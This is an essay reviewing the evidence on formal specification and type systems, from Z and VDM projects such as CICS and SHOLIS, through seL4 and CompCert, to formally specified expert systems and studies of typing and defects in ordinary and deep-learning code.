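In *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?*, Lamport and Paulson argue that a specification language may be better off without either kind of type. The paper, which a journal published in 1999 as an invited polemic, presents both sides of the question. They accept that types do more good than harm in programming languages, where types save hours of debugging. But nobody runs a specification, so they think that benefit does not carry over.

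One of their examples is an array A whose positions are natural numbers. The formula "if i − j ≥ 0, then A[i − j] = A[i − j]" is trivially true, but a typed logic in a well-known textbook forbids it because i − j might be negative, and A[i − j] would then have no type. That makes it awkward to reason about a program that checks that i − j ≥ 0 before using the array, as it should. In ordinary set theory, which has no types, A[−1] is some unknown value, and the formula is true whatever that value is.

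Types can also change what a specification means. Suppose a step reduces n by one, written n′ = n − 1. If n is an integer, the step is always possible. If n is a natural number, the declaration implicitly adds the condition n > 0, because n′ must also be a natural number. An algorithm proved correct for integers may therefore fail for natural numbers, although every natural number is an integer. Lamport admits that he once made this mistake and wrote incorrect proofs of several algorithms. Set theory can mislead too, because n = n′ + 1 is not equivalent to n′ = n − 1 when nothing requires n′ to be a number.

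Their complaint about flexibility applies to a rule store. If one rule concludes that the group is "child" and another that the dose is 300, the legal values include both words and numbers. Under a simple type system, all members of a set must have the same type, so the developer has to define a new type with a tag for words and a tag for numbers. In set theory, the developer can take the union of the set of words and the set of numbers.

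Types that include conditions solve the array problem, but checking them can require much of the program's correctness proof. Lamport and Paulson describe a program that adds items to a list and removes them, with n always equal to the list's length. It removes an item only when n > 0. The type checker can show that the program never removes an item from an empty list only if the type declarations include the fact that n equals the length, which is the invariant the developer set out to prove. The rules for such types are also hard to get right, and PVS, a proof system that uses them, had several bugs that made it unsound.

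Lamport and Paulson concede that types have two substantial benefits. A careful proof would reveal any error that a simple type checker finds, but people seldom prove anything about large specifications, and type checking can then catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Types also save a theorem prover work. To swap the terms of (x + 1) + y, an untyped prover must first establish that x + 1 is a real number, which a typed system gets from type checking. The record of existing provers didn't show which approach was better, since the typed HOL and the untyped Boyer-Moore prover had both verified many systems over more than a decade. Lamport and Paulson suggest an untyped language with optional type annotations, so that a developer can ignore a warning from the type checker.

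Most industrial users of VDM and Z stopped at the specification, so the first concession covers most of their work. Bowen's *Formal Methods* describes one such user, the British air-traffic project iFACTS. Its developers wrote Z in Microsoft Word documents of up to 1,000 pages and ran a type checker called fuzz from inside Word. Few readers would notice every misused name in a document of that size.

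### CICS and its disputed figures

The best-known use of Z was on CICS, the IBM software that processes transactions for banks and retailers. CICS had well over half a million lines of code by 1988. Oxford University and IBM Hursley worked on CICS together under a contract that ran from the end of 1981 to 1993, and describing the software helped shape Z. Developers used Z for parts of the CICS/ESA 3.1 release. A chart by Iain Houston of IBM and Steve King of Oxford compared two development methods used on that release and showed that the developers who used Z found more of their problems early and had fewer problems overall.

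The best-known claims about the CICS project were that customers reported less than half the normal number of errors and that development cost 9% less. The project won a Queen's Award in 1992. Finney and Fenton later examined the public documents in *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z* (1996) and concluded that the case study was valuable but that the evidence did not support its figures. Jones and Thomas still treat the chart as clear support for formal methods. Both had a stake in the field. Jones helped develop VDM and consulted on the CICS project, and Thomas co-founded Praxis, which sold formally specified software.

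No second team built the same CICS components without Z for comparison, so the parts specified in Z may have been easier to build, or their developers more skilled.

IBM did not keep Z either. When some of the original participants met in 2011, they found little trace of it at Hursley. Jones and King attribute this to supporters moving to other jobs and less sympathetic managers taking over. One fairly senior manager had replied "I hate mathematics" when told that Z was only mathematical notation.

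### CDIS: better after delivery, for some reason

Praxis built CDIS, an information system for the air-traffic controllers of London's five airports. While bidding for the contract, Praxis wrote a VDM specification to find out what the customer meant, and sent more than 100 requests for clarification. It was then confident enough to promise to repair any major fault for free for five years, on a contract worth more than its annual turnover.

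Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, analysed the records of the CDIS project, which produced about 200,000 lines of C. The developers designed some modules with VDM, some with VDM and a notation for concurrent processes, some as finite-state machines, and the user interface with informal pseudocode. Tian (2014) summarises the results in the lecture notes *Empirical Software Engineering*. Pfleeger and Hatton traced around 3,000 fault reports, filed between 1990 and delivery in June 1992, to the modules that the developers changed in response. They found no significant difference between formally and informally designed modules. System and acceptance testing revealed about two thirds of the faults, so the formal specification had not led the developers to find most faults at the start of the project.

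The formally designed modules did better in unit testing and after delivery, though the results did not distinguish one formal method from another. An audit found that the code was simple and its modules loosely connected, which would also make it easier to test, but this could not be attributed to the design methods. The study was inconclusive, and it too lacked a control, since the choice of method depended on the kind of component. User interfaces, for example, may need more changes than other modules regardless of the notation their designers use.

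The customer's experience is more striking, although anecdotal, and is at least evidence about reliability in use. Jones and Thomas report that CDIS failed so rarely that, after a few years, the air-traffic service had to ask Praxis to retrain its staff in how to restart it.

### SHOLIS: proof and testing on the same project

SHOLIS warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the safe limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Praxis wrote the software under a British defence standard that required formal methods. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues recorded how many faults each activity found and how much effort it took. Steve King had earlier worked on CICS, and his co-authors worked for Praxis.

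The requirements contained over 4,000 statements in English. The developers turned them into a specification of about 300 pages in Z and English, and wrote the code in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada with annotations for proof. The code had about 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, and 20,000 lines of proof annotations. The proofs fell into two groups:

- About 150 proofs about the Z documents, mostly that operations were possible and had the expected preconditions. Engineers wrote these by hand, over some 500 pages.
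- About 9,000 proof obligations for the code, generated by a tool. Of these, 3,100 concerned what the code should do, and 5,900 the absence of run-time errors such as overflow or division by zero. A program discharged 6,800 of them automatically.

The project took 19 person-years and found 330 faults. *Fault Breakdown*, a page at the University of Texas, lists each phase's share of the faults and effort. The last column below is calculated from those shares and the project totals.

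| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Z documents | 16% | 2.5% | about 111 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | about 39 |
| Integration test | 1.25% | 1% | about 22 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | about 20 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25% | 1.5% | about 14 |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | about 11 |

By this measure, Z proof was ten times as productive as unit testing, but proof came first, when there were more faults left to find. A comparison with writing system tests is stronger evidence for proof. While the provers worked on the Z specification, a separate team put similar effort into writing system tests from it. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. Both groups worked after formal reviews of the specification.

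Many of the faults were of the kinds shown in the rule store example. Eleven were operations that contradicted themselves or an invariant, seven were missing cases, and four were missing requirements that something stay the same. The engineer noticed some faults before any proof failed, because proving something about the specification required understanding it well. King and colleagues count this as a benefit of proof, though another equally demanding exercise might have had the same effect.

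Proof of the code came after much of the testing and mostly found run-time errors that were unlikely to occur. It also revealed a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. A developer put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons on the test installation.

Testing found faults that proof could not detect. Two critical calculations were wrong because of rounding, which SPARK's model of arithmetic did not represent precisely. The faults found during system validation were often in the requirements, or in how the developers had translated them into Z.

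King and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one commercial project, had too few faults for firm statistics, and had not seriously analysed how severe the faults were. Their SHOLIS study compares activities within the project, which helps a manager divide up a budget. Without a control, it cannot show whether the finished system was more reliable than one built without proof. A chart in Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* has the same weakness. It gives a defect density of 0.04 for a Praxis system and 1.05 for software from organisations with the most disciplined development processes, but these were different products built by different people.

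Later practice at Praxis was more selective. Bowen reports that the developers of iFACTS, which had 150,000 lines of SPARK, had a Z specification and proved the code free of run-time errors, but did not think a full proof against the specification was worth the cost. They taught 75 people to read Z and only 11 to write it.

Formal verification costs much more when it starts after the code is written. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the regulator asked for formal verification of about 100,000 lines of code that Westinghouse had written without a formal specification. Jones and Thomas say the work took from 1989 to 1993, employed more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, largely because analysts had to translate the English documents into mathematics by hand.

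### Proofs that a machine checks

The Z proofs for SHOLIS were arguments on paper that other engineers reviewed. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* warns that, in the experience of people who check proofs by machine, most hand proofs are wrong, even though most of the theorems are correct. From the 2000s, researchers produced machine-checked proofs for entire practical programs.

One of the later proofs was for seL4, a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, written for the proof checker Isabelle. It took some 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools,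 whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.2. That ratio explains why so few projects followed, at least before AI systems began to reduce the effort of proof.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues were already working on CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof in Rocq that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) put CompCert through a test that none of the earlier projects had undergone. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a valid program produced different results, at least one compiler was wrong.

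"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs across the compilers tested. In CompCert, the only wrong output found came from the parts without a proof. In one case, the formal description of a processor omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor didn't support. After Leroy's team fixed such errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code. Every other compiler tested had errors in its middle stages, which are covered by the proof in CompCert.

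This is better evidence than any VDM or Z project provided, because proved and unproved programs with the same job faced the same tests. The comparison is still imperfect, because CompCert performed fewer optimisations than the large compilers it was compared with and so had fewer opportunities for error.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 faults in three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the hand-written code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 of such mismatches between a proof and the real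 product. Because the faults clustered at a few boundaries, testers could concentrate there. A testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for those boundaries detected 13 of the 16.

### What AI programs had in common with the successes

seL4 and CompCert repaid the effort of proof because they are small compared with the software that relies on them, and because people could say exactly what they should do. SHOLIS was larger, but it ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much with a heavily distributed system.

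An inference engine meets both conditions. It is a compact program with a definite job, and one engine can serve many rule bases, so a single proof would benefit all of them. The rule base, which is often large and still changing, meets neither. Change alone need not rule out formal methods. The requirements for CDIS changed hundreds of times, and its developers used the formal specification to trace which code each change affected. The greater obstacle is that often nobody has a statement of the right answers that is independent of the rules. The rule store's invariant ensures that "child" is a permitted conclusion, but no invariant in the store can establish that a 15-year-old should count as a child. Anyone applying Z to a knowledge-based system therefore had to decide whether to specify the engine, the knowledge or both.

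Programs that run neural networks have a similar division. Matrix multiplication has an exact definition, and a proof can show that a routine does it correctly up to rounding, but nobody has an equally exact definition of which photographs show a cat.

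## What happened when knowledge-based systems were formally specified?

Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, researchers wrote formal specifications of inference engines, bodies of knowledge, and complete problem solvers. Some used notations for specifying ordinary software, mainly Z. Others thought those notations left out an important part of expertise and designed their own.

The engine was the easiest part to specify first. *Formal methods in knowledge engineering* (van Harmelen and Fensel, 1995) lists several examples. Craig used Z to specify a rule engine, ELEKTRA, and a blackboard system, CASSANDRA, in which separate modules cooperate by reading and changing a shared store of partial results. Milnes used Z to specify Soar, a general architecture for modelling human thought. Such a specification covers every rule base the engine might run, so it cannot show that any particular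 rule is right.

In a 1993 article, Krause, Fox and colleagues asked whether anyone could formally specify a medical decision-support system. They used Z to describe the medical knowledge in the Oxford System of Medicine, a program meant to help general practitioners.

Plant began earlier in a project, with the interviews in which an expert explains the subject. His method, published in 1991, turned interviews about soil erosion into a Z specification. He deliberately put few type restrictions on the first representation of what the expert had said, which fits the usual argument for untyped prototypes. But Z is typed, so before finishing the specification the developer has to settle which distinctions the expert draws.

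### Payne's four attempts at one problem

The most detailed account of building a system from a specification is *AI Tools* (Payne, 1990), a master's thesis from the University of Southampton. Payne set out to solve an apparently simple problem using KEE, a commercial tool that combined frames, rules and several other ways of representing knowledge.

The problem was to assemble a computer system from modules, each of which requires some services and supplies others. The user states which services the finished system should require and supply, and the program looks for sets of modules that match this specification. In one test, the specified system required service A and supplied B, C, D and E, and modules AA and BB together were enough to build it.

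Payne first wrote, in relatively little time, a Lisp search program that found four ways to build a Unix system. He then tried to do the same with KEE's rules and its "worlds", which let a program explore alternative sets of facts side by side, but failed after a great deal of work because he could not control the order of reasoning. Suppose one rule concludes C from P and Q, and another concludes P from R and S. With one of KEE's settings on, the engine recorded P as soon as it had found R and S; with the setting off, it waited until it had also proved Q. The order of the conditions within a rule also mattered, and it was not always clear in which world the engine was looking for a fact. KEE also did not detect misspelt variable and function names, which a language with declarations would have reported.

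A third version, written in Prolog, worked. It found its first solution to the Unix problem in about five seconds, though it was still searching for others after 20 minutes.

For the fourth version Payne went back to KEE, but this time he wrote a Z specification first and used only KEE's worlds and forward-chaining rules. The specification had two basic types, module and service, with functions giving the services that each module requires and supplies. It defined what counts as a solution and described a search that starts with no modules and adds one at each step. Payne translated the parts one by one: the modules' properties became slots restricted to lists of services, the steps became rules, and the test for a solution became a Lisp function.

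The first translation found the solution AA and BB, but it also reported sets that added unnecessary modules to a solution, such as AA, BB and DD. Payne refined the specification so that the search stopped at each solution and ignored any set that contained an earlier solution. He then changed the rules to match and continued in this way, testing each refinement before making the next.

Payne called formal specification "a tremendous help". His experiment can't show how much of the help came from Z, because other things had changed too. The fourth version solved a simplified problem, without the "hidden" services that the Lisp and Prolog programs could handle. It used much less of KEE, and by then Payne had already solved the problem twice. He didn't prove anything about the program, although he thought a developer might use the Z specification to do so.

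The specification prohibited any module from both requiring and supplying the same service, but Payne did not implement the check. The specification also did not cover KEE's control settings, so he still had to add a special slot to keep the rules in order and choose the engine's search method by hand. These settings had caused most of his earlier trouble, and a proof about the Z specification would not have revealed any mistake in them.

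In 2003, researchers respecified an existing insulin-dosing adviser in B, a method Abrial developed after Z, and compared the specification with the adviser's C and C++ code. Such a comparison supplies the redundancy that Rushby found missing from rule bases. It works best when the specification has an independent source, because someone who writes it by reading the code may copy the code's mistakes.

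### Specifying the order of reasoning

Payne had to specify a search as well as its result. In *Formal specification languages in knowledge and software engineering*, Fensel (1995) argues that this is typical of knowledge-based systems. Diagnosis is easy to specify as finding the causes that explain the symptoms, but there may be no efficient way to compute them from that definition alone. Experts manage by using rules of thumb about what to consider and when. They also tend to know how to do their work without being able to define its correct result. A specification that covers only inputs and outputs therefore omits much of what the developer learned from them.

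Existing notations were awkward for expressing the order of reasoning. When Nakagawa and colleagues specified a small scheduling system in the algebraic language OBJ, the order was implicit in the axioms and in the way OBJ rewrites one expression as another. In the early 1990s, researchers, mostly in Europe, designed languages that made the order explicit. Many of these languages followed KADS, a method for building knowledge-based systems that describes expertise in three layers: domain facts, the kinds of inference that use them, and the order of those inferences.

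Fensel illustrates the languages with a tiny diagnostic system. In (ML)², which came from the University of Amsterdam, the domain layer begins by declaring a type for each name:

| Name | Declared type |
|---|---|
| no-fever, low-fever, high-fever | Symptom |
| influenza, pneumonia, healthy | Disease |
| caused-by | Relation between a symptom and a disease, in that order |
| prefer | Relation between two diseases |
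| probability | Function that gives each disease a real number |

No fever means the patient is healthy, a low fever may come from influenza or pneumonia, and a high fever comes from pneumonia. The probability of being healthy is 0.5, of influenza 0.1 and of pneumonia 0.05, and the system prefers the more probable of any two conditions.

If a developer swaps the arguments and writes caused-by(influenza, low-fever), a type checker can reject the line because influenza is not a symptom. It can't catch a swap in "prefer", because both arguments are diseases. The result is a well-typed specification of a system that always picks the least probable disease.

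The inference layer defines two steps, "generate" and "select", without mentioning medicine. "Generate" takes a finding and returns every hypothesis that could explain it. "Select" returns the preferred hypothesis. A separate mapping connects findings to symptoms and hypotheses to diseases. With another mapping, the same two steps could diagnose a faulty machine.

The task layer gives the order. In KARL, a language from the University of Karlsruhe, it is two lines long:

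```
hypothesis := generate(finding)
diagnosis  := select(hypothesis)
```

For a patient with a low fever, "generate" returns influenza and pneumonia. "Select" compares 0.1 with 0.05 and returns influenza.

Fensel's Z version expresses this much by defining an operation for each step and joining the operations in sequence. But Z has no loops, and many expert strategies repeat a step until something changes. VDM has loops, though it provides them for the later design of a program. (ML)² needs a loop even in this case, because its "generate" step produces one hypothesis at a time. The task layer has to repeat the step while any hypotheses remain, and keep a history to avoid producing the same one twice. In KARL, a single step returns all the hypotheses.

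(ML)² allows all of first-order logic, including statements that no program can decide in general, whereas KARL restricts the developer to simpler if-then statements, close to those of Prolog, so that a computer can run the specification. The developer can then show an expert how it behaves, but has to decide some details that a specification might have left open.

### Reasoning by proposal and test

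DESIRE, which comes from the Free University of Amsterdam and does not follow KADS, divides a system into modules that reason separately. The modules pass each other results, questions and goals, and each can treat a fact as true, false or unknown. Another set of rules decides which module runs next.

In Fensel's example, one module proposes hypotheses, another tests them against the symptoms, and a third represents the user. The first module begins by proposing that the patient is healthy. The second can't confirm this without information about fever, so it stops and passes the question to the user. If the user answers "low", the second module finds that "healthy" is false and reports back. The first then proposes influenza or pneumonia, and the cycle continues until the second module confirms a proposal or the first has none left.

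This specification includes the conversation with the user, which the KADS languages leave out. DESIRE defines a system's behaviour as the whole sequence of states it passes through, whereas (ML)² and KARL relate a program's starting state to its final state. A developer would need the sequence to specify, for instance, that a system must ask about allergies before it suggests a drug, but DESIRE's control rules could not yet refer to earlier states.

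This flexibility has drawbacks. Fensel finds DESIRE specifications hard to understand because the effect of one control rule may depend on details in several modules. As in other rule systems, the combined behaviour of the control rules is also hard to predict. The specification leaves some choices to the interpreter. In the example, a high fever confirms both influenza and pneumonia, and the system stops at the first hypothesis it confirms. The diagnosis therefore depends on which one it proposes first, and a developer who runs the specification once will see only one of the possible answers.

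The medical facts have changed as well. In the DESIRE version, which Fensel adapted from an earlier example, a low fever rules out pneumonia and a high fever is compatible with influenza. In the other versions, a low fever may indicate pneumonia and a high fever never indicates influenza. Both sets of facts fit their declarations, so a type checker cannot be used to determine which is medically better.

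### The designers compare their languages

Fensel compared five languages from knowledge engineering with six from software engineering. The table gives his judgements for the languages described here.

| Language | How it expresses the order of steps | Means of describing domain concepts | Proof obligations | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDM | Procedures, for use in design | Basic | Yes | Partly |
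| Z | Sequence and choice, without loops | Basic | Yes | No |
| (ML)² | Procedures | Basic | No | No |
| KARL | Procedures | Rich | No | Yes |
| DESIRE | Control rules | Basic | No | Yes |

"Basic" means types, functions and relations. KARL counts as "rich" because it adds classes that inherit properties from one another, and attributes with restricted values. Fensel had helped develop KARL, and he acknowledges that the comparison is not neutral, since it uses the needs of knowledge-based systems as its standard.

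In the column on proof, none of the five languages from Fensel's own field, knowledge engineering, came with proof obligations, so a developer who used them would not get the kind of check that had exposed faults in the SHOLIS specification. Fensel's explanation is that software engineers had started 25 years earlier, and that developers still trying to extract knowledge from an expert get more help from a prototype than from a proof. He mentions one exception, work by Aben that gave individual inference steps preconditions and postconditions.

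Aben also produced one of the few counts in this literature. KADS came with a library of standard inference steps, described in ordinary language, which developers were supposed to reuse. Van Harmelen and Fensel report that Aben looked at nine papers that used the step called "abstract" and found that only one used it as originally defined. Some of the others gave it a different number of inputs. A declared type would have exposed that difference at once, but exposing the rest would have required a formal definition. The count is good evidence that the informal descriptions were ambiguous, but it does not measure how many of the resulting systems gave wrong answers.

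Van Harmelen and Fensel list ten languages based on KADS alone, and work on four had already stopped. They concede that formal methods had not yet reached industrial use in knowledge engineering. When they answer the objections that formal methods are useful only for safety-critical systems or never worked in software engineering, almost all their examples come from conventional software, such as CICS.

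### What can anyone check without a specification?

Meseguer and Preece (1995), in *Verification and validation of knowledge-based systems with formal specifications*, argue that, strictly speaking, nobody can verify a program without a specification. The anomaly checkers of the 1980s, which seemed to work without one, relied on an unstated requirement that applied to every system, such as that rules must not contradict each other. Meseguer and Preece compare this to checking that a numerical program never overflows, which is useful but does not show that the program computes the right numbers.

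To find wrong answers, a checker needs requirements specific to the domain. For example, a diagnostic system must not ignore a cause that could kill the patient, even if it is improbable.

Fensel's little system breaks this requirement. Given a low fever, it returns influenza and drops pneumonia, which is half as likely. It does exactly what its specification prescribes, and every term has the right type. The fault appears only when somebody writes the requirement down separately, for example as

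∀ f, d: caused-by(f, d) ∧ dangerous(d) ⇒ d ∈ reported(f)

where "dangerous" marks the diseases that a doctor must not overlook and reported(f) is the set of diseases the system mentions for the finding f. If pneumonia is dangerous, a low fever is a counterexample.

Meseguer and Preece want both a "black box" specification, which defines acceptable results, and a "glass box" specification, which describes how the system should reach them. Developers can check the second against the first before they write the program. The languages of the time tended to merge the two, so a checker had the expert's method but no separate statement of what it should achieve. Fensel agreed that the languages lacked a description of the overall result, and expected researchers to derive one by working backwards from the procedures.

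A formal specification has more modest uses too. Declared types let a tool look for mismatches, and declared modules let it look for interference between parts of a system. If a computer can run the specification, developers can test the finished program by comparing its answers with the specification's. Meseguer and Preece still consider that testing necessary, because people usually translate specifications into code by hand.

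The main objection is that such specifications may be impossible to write. Plant, who had his own specification method, conceded that a total specification can be written only for trivial problems. Van Harmelen and Fensel reply to a stronger objection, that an expert's "soft" knowledge can't be formalised at all. If that were true, they say, nobody could write an expert system either, since a program is a formal object. This rebuts the stronger objection but not Plant's, because a developer can write precise rules for the cases an expert has described and still have no definition of the right answer for the others.

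Meseguer and Preece mention a way round the problem, taken from Bellman, in which developers specify separate aspects of a system as "mini-models" and check the program against each. Nobody can derive a whole program from such fragments, but a developer can require that no dose exceed a ceiling, or that no report omit a dangerous disease, without a complete theory of medicine. This seems the most practical position in the dispute, and it resembles how Praxis later used proof selectively on iFACTS.

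Even partial proofs took work, because few of the special-purpose languages had well-developed proof techniques. General-purpose notations did, but Meseguer and Preece cite a 1988 paper by Haugh, who had applied VDM, as evidence that these notations were very laborious to use on knowledge-based systems. Meseguer and Preece knew of no practical experience with using formal specifications to check such systems, so the benefits they described were predictions.

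In *On the Soundness and Safety of Expert Systems*, also from 1993, Fox questioned how much success would achieve, arguing that soundness is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Soundness here covers the whole system, including whether it reasons correctly from its knowledge, so it is broader than the type soundness of a programming language. An unsound adviser may recommend anything, but even a sound one can harm a patient if its knowledge omits a hazard or if it meets a situation nobody foresaw. Fox's view is compatible with Meseguer and Preece's. Their requirement about dangerous diseases is an attempt to write a hazard into the specification, and it protects patients only from the hazards somebody thought to include.

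### Typed knowledge and clinical guidelines

The types in (ML)² distinguish symptoms from diseases but allow any disease as a diagnosis for any patient. Type theory, the basis of proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq, can be stricter. Shiu's 1996 thesis applied type theory to semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled links between concepts. KOS-TL (2026) is a proposal for representing knowledge with types.

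Fensel's example can show what dependent types would add. Let Diagnosis(f) be the type of pairs (d, p), where d is a disease and p is a proof of caused-by(f, d). A program can construct a value of type Diagnosis(low-fever) that contains influenza, because the facts supply the proof, but it can't do the same for Diagnosis(no-fever), because no such proof exists. Every diagnosis then includes a proof that a checker can verify without relying on the program that produced it.

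The justification is reliable only if the caused-by table is correct, which the checker assumes, much as Liquid Haskell accepts a condition marked "assume". The two versions of Fensel's table would justify different diagnoses for the same fever. The checker would also still accept a pair containing only influenza for a patient with a low fever. To rule that out, the type would have to include the requirement about dangerous diseases.

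In medicine, attention moved from the expert's private rules to published clinical guidelines, which have the advantage that a committee has already agreed on the text. PROforma, a language that Fox helped to develop, represents a guideline as a set of tasks, which can request information, choose between options, carry out an action, or group other tasks into a plan. The formal semantics that Sutton and Fox published for PROforma in 2003 defines when an engine may start, complete or discard each task, so two engines running the same guideline should not differ in the way that two readers of a KADS description could. MediK, a more recent guideline language, has a formal semantics that a computer can run, written in a framework called K.

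A formal semantics makes some failures easier to recognise. If an engine skips a question about allergies that the guideline requires at that point, it has failed, whatever happens to the patient. This weakens one of Rushby's objections to reliability figures for AI programs, but no published study appears to compare how often formally specified knowledge-based systems and ordinary ones fail in use. Payne reported whether he could get a program to work, Aben counted inconsistent definitions, and the 1995 comparisons rated the features of languages.

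## Would types catch the faults found in machine-learning programs?

Researchers have tried to measure whether types reduce defects in ordinary programs. Their results are a useful starting point for machine-learning code, most of which is in dynamically typed Python.

### Types and defects in ordinary code

JavaScript is dynamically typed too, and a JavaScript program can add the number 3 to the text "0" and get "30". Flow and TypeScript are checkers that reject such a program if someone declares that both arguments must be numbers. To estimate how many real bugs they would catch, Gao, Bird and Barr drew 400 fixed bugs at random from public GitHub projects (*To Type or Not to Type*, 2017). They went back to the version just before each fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran both checkers. Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval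 from 11.5% to 18.5%.

This probably understates how many mistakes types catch, because developers find many type errors before they share their code. On the other hand, the annotators had read each fix and knew where to look, which may have raised the count. The study also provides little evidence about failures in use. The two checkers together caught 63 bugs, but Gao and colleagues could confirm only seven of these as having reached users in a release.

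Most of the bugs that neither checker caught were failures to meet the specification, but a richer type system would have helped with some of the others. TypeScript 2.0 introduced an option that makes programmers declare which values may be missing. With this option, the checker caught 22 bugs that the previous version had missed, an increase of 58%.

A much larger study, published in 2014, compared whole languages. It covered 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages and counted the commits (recorded changes to the code) whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix". Its statistical model was

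log(expected bug fixes) = β₀ + β₁ log(commits) + β₂ log(age) + β₃ log(size) + β₄ log(developers) + β(language)

The last term is the language's association with bug fixes after the model adjusts for the other terms. For Haskell it was −0.23, and e^(−0.23) is about 0.79, so Haskell projects had about a fifth fewer bug fixes than average. For C++ it was +0.23, which means about a quarter more. Eleven languages differed significantly from the average, and many readers took the study as evidence for static typing.

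In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found serious errors. The earliest commit labelled "TypeScript" dated from 2003, years before the language existed, because some translation files have the same extension. Professional developers checked a sample of the commits labelled as bug fixes and judged that 36% were not bug fixes. One had been included because its message contained the word "infix", which includes "fix".

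After Berger and colleagues allowed for such errors, only four languages still clearly differed from the average: C++ had more bug fixes, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. The differences had also shrunk, to about 11% for Haskell. Even these results don't favour static typing, because C++ is statically typed while Clojure and Ruby are dynamically typed.

Ray, Devanbu and Filkov defended their original work in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019). They argued that one of the statistical corrections was too strict and that the reanalysis largely reproduced their findings, but they agreed that the effects are small and may not exist. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) found no simple, general answer in the same data, partly because projects differ so much.

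Experiments can separate the effect of types from that of a language's other features. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) measured how long programmers took to make code pass its tests in Java and in Groovy, with Groovy used as Java without type declarations. Types saved time when programmers had to use undocumented classes or fix type errors, but made no significant difference when they had to fix errors in the program's behavior, such as using an object in a way its design did not allow.

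Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one from 2010, 49 people wrote a scanner, which splits text into symbols, and then a parser, which works out the text's structure. Those without static types finished the scanner sooner, in 5.2 hours on average according to *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems* (2011), but the two groups' parsers did not differ significantly. Prechelt and Tichy had 34 people write C with and without checks on function arguments. The checks saved significant time on one of two tasks. *evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014) estimates the penalty for working without them at about 10%, roughly a fifth of the variation between programmers.

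These experiments mostly measured how long people took to write or repair a program, which matters to an employer but is not reliability.

### What goes wrong in machine-learning programs

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program runs the network on examples, measures its error with a loss function, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. Even correct code can produce a bad network if the examples or settings are bad.

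Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues collected such faults for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019). They read 1,059 items from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, of which 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who mentioned faults another 226 times.

Arrays of the wrong shape, meaning the wrong number of rows, columns or further dimensions, account for at least 43 of the 149 faults (29%) from GitHub and Stack Overflow, but about 3% in the interviews. The people interviewed talked more about missing or wrong preparation of data, badly designed networks, too little data and wrong labels. One likely reason for the difference is that a shape fault usually stops the program with an error message, which makes it much easier for a stranger on a forum to help with than a network that is less accurate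 than hoped.

Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers which faults they had encountered and how much effort it took to identify and fix them. The last column below is a judgement based on the descriptions of the faults.

| Fault | Developers who had met it | Of those, rated the effort "high" | Could a type catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor (array) shape | 67% | 0% | Yes, if types include shapes |
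| Wrong input to a layer or function | 62% | 0% | Usually |
| Wrong layer properties | 76% | 6% | Sizes that don't fit, but not a poor choice of size |
| Wrong use of a library | 67% | 21% | Wrong arguments, but seldom a missing call |
| Wrong use of a graphics processor | 52% | 27% | Some, if types record where data are stored |
| Wrong loss function | 65% | 31% | Rarely |
| Bad validation or testing | 60% | 33% | Some bad splits, if types record dates or origins |
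| Wrong preparation of data | 86% | 33% | Some, if types separate raw from prepared data |
| Bad settings, such as the learning rate | 86% | 44% | Only values outside a declared range |
| Bad training data | 95% | 78% | Rarely |

So the faults that types catch best are the ones developers find easy to fix. The percentages are rough because there were only 21 respondents, but the gap between 0% and 78% is too wide to be just noise.

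Newer collections use the same taxonomy, and their counts depend heavily on how researchers choose and classify the faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists 25 defects from one benchmark. Seven are bad settings and five are unsuitable activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output. Only one is a wrong tensor shape, and only one is a wrong use of a library. The defects were selected to compare real faults with artificial ones, so the counts don't show how common each kind of fault is. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) classifies faults by what the repair changed, so one repair can count as several faults.

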